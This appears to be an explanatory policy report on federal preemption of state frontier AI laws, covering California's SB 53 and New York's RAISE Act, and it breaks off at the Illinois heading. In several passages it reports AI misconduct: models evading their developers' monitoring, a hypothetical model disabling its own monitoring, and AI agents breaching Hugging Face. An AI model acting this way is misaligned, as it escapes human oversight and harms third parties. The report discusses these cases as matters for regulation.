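# Federal preemption of state frontier AI laws and what government would still know

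## How governments learn about frontier AI, and how federal law overrides state law

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a few private companies build them. Those companies test a model during training and again before release, so they are the first to learn what it can do and how it fails. Governments mostly find out later, and mostly from the companies. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to narrow this gap by requiring the largest developers to report safety incidents to state bodies and publish documents about how they manage risk. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to override such laws, with or without a federal rule to replace them. The dispute is therefore partly about visibility, meaning the information about frontier AI development that a public body holds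 or can compel.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model named Mythos to a restricted group of users. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the release prompted the White House to explore, for the first time under the second Trump administration, government review of the strongest models before launch. Some federal staff may have known about Mythos earlier, because Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, though no law had required it to sign one.

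### Frontier models, large developers and internal use

The state laws, and the main federal bill that would replace them, define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as one addition or multiplication. The threshold dates back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. In a Federal Register notice (2024), the Commerce Department defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold. In the same notice, the department judged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024 and estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have anything to report.

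A computing threshold is practical because a company knows before it starts training whether its model will exceed it, but it does not measure what the finished model can do. The European Union sets its threshold lower and lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, so its rules cover more models than any current US state law does.

The heaviest state duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A young company that has raised enough money for a very large training run but still has little revenue is exempt from these duties.

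Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it never releases. A law that imposes duties only when a model is released does not cover this use. Employees may use a new model to write code or run experiments for months before the public learns it exists, and outsiders would see no sign of a serious failure during that time.

### Six channels, and which of them carry compulsion

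Public bodies can learn about frontier AI through mandatory reports, published documents, audits, whistleblowers, voluntary testing and subpoenas. Mandatory reports and responses to subpoenas are legally required, while published documents and audits are required only under certain statutes. No law requires developers to take part in voluntary testing or employees to come forward.

A statute or regulation that requires reports specifies which events or activities must be reported, to which office and by what deadline. The state frontier laws require reports of critical safety incidents, which they define by four conditions. Officials can learn from mandatory reports about events they would not have known to ask about. The weakness is that the company first decides whether an event fits the definition, and officials who never receive a report will seldom be able to dispute that decision.

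Anyone can read published documents, including officials in states with no AI law. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals from US states, the EU, an international summit and Anthropic, and found that all nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework. The framework sets out which severe harms the company guards against, how it assesses them and what it does to reduce them. A statute can require the company to publish its framework, but the company still writes the text and may redact or summarize the published version to protect commercial secrets.

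An audit partly addresses that problem by putting an outside evaluator between the company and the public body. Legislators have hesitated to require one. California legislators added a compulsory outside evaluator to SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in July 2025, then removed it before final passage. California and New York ended up asking developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while Illinois made audits mandatory.

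Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against staff who report a danger. Officials learn of the danger this way only if someone who knows about it is willing to risk reporting it, and the report may come late. But it may also include information the company would have left out of its own report.

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are the main American example of voluntary testing. Government testers can learn a lot from direct access to a model before release, perhaps more than from any written report, but the company can withdraw. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments oblige companies to share only what they want to share, when they want to share it.

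Companies may feel pressure to cooperate with the government even when the law doesn't require it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, which blocked access for people who are not US citizens. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, interprets the controls as a signal that the scheme was not really voluntary. That is an inference about motive, and the Department may simply have had security grounds. But other developers could draw the same inference and cooperate more readily as a result.

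A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. It is the most forceful of the six channels, but an official has to know roughly what to look for before issuing one. Some statutes combine the subpoena with a general power to demand reports. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial capacity for national defense, authorized the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect records and premises, and to take sworn testimony. This authority expressly covered studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that they must answer its industrial surveys under the Act.

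### The federal reporting duty that ended in 2025

The federal government once used that power on AI developers. Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their ongoing and planned training of powerful models, the measures that protected the models' weights (the numerical parameters that make a model work) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule under which any company that had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would notify the Bureau every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The Institute for Law & AI noted that violations could bring civil and criminal penalties, and expected the duty to last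 unless the next administration dropped it. President Donald Trump revoked the order within days of taking office in January 2025, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported. The Bureau's rule appears never to have become final. It would have added section 702.7 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, but an unofficial copy of *15 CFR Part 702* from August 2026 ends at section 702.6. The revocation removed the instruction to collect this information from AI developers but left the Defense Production Act unchanged.

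Since then, the mandatory reporting requirements written specifically for frontier developers have come from the states. Whether they remain in force depends on how Congress and the courts handle preemption.

### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two types. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that it displaces certain state laws. In implied preemption, no such provision covers the case, and a court infers the displacement from the structure and purpose of the federal law. A court may infer that Congress has taken over a whole field, such as nuclear safety. More often,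 the court decides whether a particular state law conflicts with a federal one.

Conflict preemption takes two forms. Federal law overrides a state law if nobody could obey both at once. The Supreme Court's example was a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8 percent, which together would make it illegal to sell any avocado in that state. Federal law also overrides a state law that is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. This second test is much looser, and Justice Clarence Thomas rejects it altogether because it lets judges strike down state laws over purposes that appear nowhere in the federal text.

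The effect of a federal rule on state reporting duties depends mainly on whether the rule is a ceiling or a floor. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while floor preemption displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. Suppose a state requires developers to report a serious incident to a state office within 15 days, and Congress then passes a law requiring them to report it to a federal agency within 30 days. Under a ceiling, the developer has to meet only the 30-day deadline, and the state office receives no report unless the federal law provides for one. Under a floor, the 15-day deadline remains in force because it is stricter, so the developer must report to the state by day 15 and to the federal agency by day 30.

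If Congress in this example had said nothing about state law, a developer could obey both deadlines, so the avocado type of conflict would not arise. A court might still find the state deadline an obstacle to federal law if it concluded that Congress had chosen 30 days to give companies time to investigate. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on this kind of question in car-safety cases. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it held that federal regulators had meant to leave carmakers a choice among restraint systems, so an injured person could not sue under state law over a missing airbag. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules let carmakers choose between types of seatbelt, but the Court found that this choice was not a significant federal objective and let the state claim proceed.

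An express preemption clause removes some of this doubt, but its effect depends on its exact wording. Many federal statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court applied such a clause to strike down California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both sets of rules. Under the same wording, however, the Court has let states keep requirements that match the federal ones in substance. A state might therefore copy a federal AI reporting duty word for word and change only who receives the report. Courts would probably have to decide whether a second recipient makes the duty "different."

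Congress often adds a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that a preemption clause leaves in force. These clauses protect less than they seem to. The statute in *Geier* had one that preserved liability under common law, the law judges develop through cases. The Court relied on it to read the express preemption clause narrowly, but still held that the lawsuit failed because it conflicted with federal objectives. Some state law survives even in a field that the federal government occupies. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Court allowed a worker at a nuclear laboratory to sue under state law over retaliation for reporting safety concerns, because the effect of such suits on safety decisions was not "direct and substantial". By analogy, state protection for AI whistleblowers may be harder to preempt by implication than a state reporting duty, although an express clause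 could still preempt it.

A moratorium is a ban on passing or enforcing state laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place. A moratorium without a federal rule is unusual. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress typically replaced the state rules it removed for earlier technologies. They also note the Supreme Court's holding that the Constitution does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field. Congress must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it. The closest precedent for removing state rules while cutting federal ones is probably the airline deregulation of 1978, when Congress loosened its own economic controls and barred states from regulating rates, routes or services. A federal agency still regulated air safety.

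Some past federal laws fall between a ceiling and a floor. When Congress set national rules for nutrition labels, it let states enforce them but not change them. When it overrode state rules on vehicle emissions in 1967, it allowed California alone to seek a waiver, and carmakers adapted to two standards. Supporters of preemption for AI argue that a national industry should not have to follow many sets of rules, and that expertise is easier to build in one place. Opponents answer that states can test different rules while nobody yet knows which ones work.

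Fu and Phillips-Robins found the case for a federal rule strongest for model development, with transparency a sensible place to start, but in September 2025 they did not yet see damaging conflict among state laws. Three states have since enacted frontier laws, and CSIS found in 2026 that these largely agree on what a developer must do and differ mainly in definitions and scope. This agreement weakens the complaint that compliance is impossible and makes a single federal version easier to write.

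How much government would know after preemption depends on the rules that remain: what information developers hand over, which public body receives it, what legal compulsion applies, if any, and with whom that body may share it. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have received detailed answers from every covered developer, but the Defense Production Act barred it from disclosing them unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. A state emergency office would have had no right to see them.

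## California's SB 53: what developers must tell the state

California enacted the first of the three state frontier laws after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it would have required outside audits of the largest developers, a "kill switch" for emergencies and clearer liability for harm. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations in their June 2025 report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

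Business opposition narrowed the second bill too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the concessions. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the mandatory audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm, probably the change that most reduced what the state would learn in the law's first year.

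### Frameworks and transparency reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics. The central ones are the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or starts using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the role of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and the criteria for updating the framework. The last topic is how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

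The Legislature set no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a company can satisfy the law with a weak framework. But the law makes the framework binding, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer departs from it. The company can change its framework at any time, including to weaken it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

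A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers often release with a new model.

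The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A model used only inside the company therefore doesn't require a transparency report, however widely staff use it.

A company can also redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not entitle any state office to see that version on request, but because the company must keep it, investigators have a specific document to subpoena.

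SB 53 separately prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it prohibits large developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

### Critical safety incidents

The confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, which also coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models. The California Legislature defined the term by four categories, and any one of them is enough:

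1. Death or bodily injury that results when someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or exfiltrates them without authorization. (To exfiltrate weights is to copy them out of the company's systems.)
2. Any harm that follows from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Death or bodily injury that results from "loss of control" of a frontier model.
4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

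SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property loss.

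These definitions leave out many events that an ordinary reader would call serious. If a model acting without supervision stole $900 million from a bank and hurt nobody, the loss would be below $1 billion, so on the natural reading no catastrophic risk would have materialized. The developer would owe a report only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the deception category describes. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to an injury or a death. A single injury is enough when the cause is loss of control or stolen weights, so the reporting threshold is high mainly for harm to property and near misses.

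The Act defines critical safety incidents again in its whistleblower provisions, which are in the Labor Code. Under this second definition, the theft of model weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition determines which employees are protected, but it doesn't widen the duty to report. The mismatch may be an accident of late drafting.

Only the deception category requires no actual harm, and it depends heavily on the company's own judgment. Developers regularly run tests designed to elicit deception, and the Act excludes these, which keeps routine research findings out of the reporting system. Outside those tests, the company has to notice the deception and decide that it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act gives no measure for "materially" and doesn't define loss of control.

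Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*) reported that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. The Act gives Cal OES no power to ask the company follow-up questions. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have given federal officials that power.

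If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to "an authority" appropriate to the incident, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. Because the 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, it is not quite clear whether a developer that has notified another authority must also file the ordinary report with Cal OES. If it need not, Cal OES could learn about the most urgent incidents last.

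### Risk from models used inside the company

Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including models the public may never see. They must do this every three months unless they choose "another reasonable schedule" and tell Cal OES in writing. The Act doesn't require Cal OES to approve that schedule.

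An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments replaced public disclosure with the confidential summaries. The public can read the company's procedure for assessing internal use, Cal OES receives a summary of the findings, and the company keeps the full assessment.

The usefulness of this reporting also depends on the assessments behind it. The law requires a summary of any assessment the company carries out, and the company must follow whatever its framework promises about internal use, but the Act doesn't set how often or how thoroughly it must assess. The state may therefore get a detailed account every quarter from a careful developer and only a paragraph from a careless one. Even so, this part of SB 53 comes closest to the federal survey that ended in 2025, because the state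 receives information on a schedule and before anything has gone wrong.

### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Cal OES can't fine anyone, inspect a company or stop a model.

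Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The Attorney General also has general powers that predate SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both grounds are broader than SB 53, so they may matter a great deal if Congress preempts it.

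### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who discloses information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

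The procedural protections are fairly strong. Once an employee shows that a disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Courts can order temporary relief that stays in effect during an appeal, and an employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Each quarter, they must share the disclosures with officers and directors, except that a disclosure can't go to any officer or director it concerns as an accused party.

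Critics object mainly to whom the whistleblower protections cover. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes members of a safety team but probably not an engineer who notices a danger while training a model. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

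The word "illusion" is somewhat too strong, because the California Legislature expressly preserved the state's general whistleblower law for employees outside the definition. That law protects people who report violations of law, so an engineer who believes the company has failed to report an incident can still rely on it. It offers much less protection to an engineer who sees a grave danger that breaks no rule, which may be the more common situation in a field with few rules.

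SB 53 itself protects employees' reports to a list of recipients that includes the Attorney General but not Cal OES, the office that handles incidents. Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, and an employee presumably could too, but without that protection.

### Where the reports can travel

Once the state has a report, the Attorney General or Cal OES may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Sharing is discretionary, so no federal agency has a right to receive a report. "Appropriate state agencies" most likely means California's own, so the clause probably doesn't let Cal OES share a report with its counterpart in New York or Illinois.

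The clause covers incident reports and covered employees' reports. It does not mention the summaries about internal use, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries are the most forward-looking information that SB 53 generates, and the hardest to pass on. If a Cal OES analyst read one suggesting that an unreleased model was evading its developer's monitoring, the Act would not expressly authorize the analyst to forward it to CAISI or anyone else in the federal government. The Act does not expressly forbid this either, and officials might find authority elsewhere in state law.

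The public cannot obtain any of these three kinds of document under the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government files. Legislators had to justify the exemption with formal findings, and they reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The public instead gets anonymized, combined information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed, through an annual report the agency must send to the Legislature and the Governor beginning January 1, 2027. The Attorney General must send a similar report on covered employees' disclosures. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so a detailed description would often identify the developer. Cal OES may therefore publish little more than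 totals by category.

### Federal rules that can stand in for California's

SB 53 also lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for California's incident reporting. The federal document must contain incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

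A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to Cal OES. The state then treats it as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short of that standard, it also violates California law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

If a federal agency required developers to report the same four categories of incident within ten days, and Cal OES designated that rule, a developer could report only to the federal agency. Cal OES would receive no reports unless the agency shared them. California's Attorney General could still sue the developer for a penalty if it missed the ten-day deadline.

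The clause is a voluntary version of ceiling preemption, and it complicates the arguments on both sides. Opponents of state laws often point to duplicate reporting, but California has already offered to give up its duplicate once an adequate federal rule exists. The offer also weakens any claim that SB 53 is an obstacle to a federal reporting scheme, since a company could satisfy both governments with one filing. Supporters of a federal standard can answer that California already accepts a federal report as enough, and that Congress would only be making the arrangement uniform. But Congress would also take away California's control over the terms. Under the clause, Cal OES decides whether the federal rule is adequate and can reverse that decision, and the Attorney General can still enforce. California would normally lose all three powers under a federal ceiling, even if the federal rule were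 weaker than its own.

The substitute applies only to the section on incident reporting. The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to send summaries about internal use, come from a different section and would continue unless Congress displaced them separately.

Federal guidance documents can also qualify, even though following them is usually voluntary. If Cal OES designated one on incident reporting, a developer that opted in and then failed to follow it would violate state law, so California could penalize conduct that carries no federal penalty. For now, Cal OES has little to designate, because the federal survey of AI developers has ended.

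From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definition of a frontier model every year, and its recommendations must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes. The Act doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. A federal statute that preempted only the incident-reporting rules would therefore leave the requirement to publish frameworks in place. SB 53 itself preempts any local rule adopted from 2025 onward that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so Los Angeles or San Francisco could not add its own reporting duty.

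### The law in its first year

Cal OES receives the reports through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, developers and members of the public can use the portal to file incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially. As of May 2026, the page gave no count of reports, and the first annual report is not due until January 2027, so outsiders have had no official way to tell how many incident reports, if any, the portal has received.

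The published documents led to a dispute much sooner. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had classified the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework required special safeguards for models at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

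OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own.

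Going by the wording, the critics have the stronger procedural argument. If the safety report changed what the framework required, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification. If the report explained the existing text, OpenAI has to show that the text could be read that way before the release. The good-faith exception probably won't help, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow a framework. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, or treat an honest misreading as a minor violation when setting the penalty. Neither outcome seems to have been tested, and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

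Because the framework and the safety report were both public, the Midas Project could bring its complaint without help from Cal OES. But those documents could not settle whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy. That depended on tests that OpenAI ran and interpreted itself, and SB 53 gives no public body a right to repeat them. The law may also reward vagueness, since a company that makes precise commitments is easier to accuse than one that promises to take appropriate measures. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out how little the law demanded, since companies write their own plans and can change them.

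Implementation has raised the same problem of checking companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act before they understand a fast-moving technology may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the basis for them, while public bodies check the claims. Michael Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, have since joined organizations with a direct stake in the subject, Chen at Cal OES and Cuéllar at Anthropic.

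One early choice that the report identifies as lasting is how California triages incident information, meaning how officials decide which reports need attention first. Under the statute, Cal OES must review every incident report from a frontier developer and may review those from the public, but legislators set no order of urgency and no deadline. A short statement from a company could describe either a contained fault or the first sign of a problem that will recur elsewhere. To tell them apart, officials would need technical staff and probably the company's willingness to answer questions that it has no duty to answer.

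The report also calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Act does not fully achieve the ambition of "trust but verify." Its text covers trust in some detail, but for verification it relies on penalties after the fact, employees who come forward, and outside evaluators whom the company may choose not to hire.

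Two later laws may supply some of what is missing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. It will be hard to keep auditors independent while developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

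Newsom has since moved back toward parts of the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". By then even OpenAI had asked for stronger safeguards in SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters also listed a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents instead of 15 days, protection for contractors and former employees, auditors assigned by state officials rather than companies, and disclosure of the computing power developers devote to automating AI research.

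All of this needs legislation. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will probably decide on most of what they pass. A 48-hour deadline would also make it harder for a federal rule to substitute for the state one. A federal rule that allowed 15 days might count as substantially equivalent to the present Act, but it would be hard to call it equivalent to an Act that allowed 48 hours. Cal OES would then have to refuse or revoke the designation, and developers would owe two reports on two schedules, the kind of duplication that supporters of federal preemption complain about.

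## The New York and Illinois laws

When the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, a frontier developer will have to report the same incident to those two states within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Legislators in New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's text, including its four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The laws differ mainly in who receives the information, how soon it arrives, what more the state can ask for and with whom the state may share the information.

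### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and negotiated a chapter amendment, a follow-up statute that revises a newly signed law, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one modeled closely on SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. An early version of the bill required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition.

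New York's reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers pay DIGIT's costs in proportional shares, so it may find it easier than Cal OES to hire people who can understand the reports.

New York's reporting period is shorter than California's and can start sooner. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California's 15 days run from discovery, which SB 53 does not define. Suppose a security team finds logs on March 1 suggesting that an unreleased model disabled its own monitoring, and the company confirms this on March 14. New York's deadline would be March 4 if the logs already supported a reasonable belief, while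 California's would be March 29 if discovery means confirmation. The company could still argue that the logs did not yet show materially increased catastrophic risk, which is probably the hardest part of the definition of a critical safety incident to establish.

Every three months, large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify Cal OES. The Department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

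New York differs most from California in how it can share these summaries. DIGIT has discretion to share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover CAISI and probably Cal OES. SB 53's sharing clause leaves out the summaries and probably doesn't cover sharing with agencies in other states. California officials must also strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before they share anything, while DIGIT is allowed but not required to consider them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel between states.

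Confidentiality may be an obstacle. The RAISE Act exempts these documents from New York's public records law, but New York cannot exempt documents held by a federal agency from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The federal act's exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of a summary, but DIGIT would be relying on another government to apply it.

DIGIT can also make rules. It may consider additional reporting requirements, and the Act mentions information about the period after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore require a second, fuller report once a company has investigated, which Cal OES has no power to do. DIGIT's rulemaking power probably doesn't extend to telling companies which risk assessments to carry out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that when an assessment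 triggers a reporting duty and the law sets no minimum for assessments, a company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. Both New York and California have this problem.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and companies have until January 1 to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The statement names the company's offices, contacts and owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent, so a foreign investment fund with a 6 percent stake would be listed only if the developer were private. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that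 have filed, which will show the public which companies accept that the law applies to them.

Failing to file, or leaving false information uncorrected, costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Violating the reporting and publication duties carries larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York has launched a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The RAISE Act gives the center no right to access companies' models, so it will need their cooperation to evaluate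 unreleased systems.

### Illinois's SB 315

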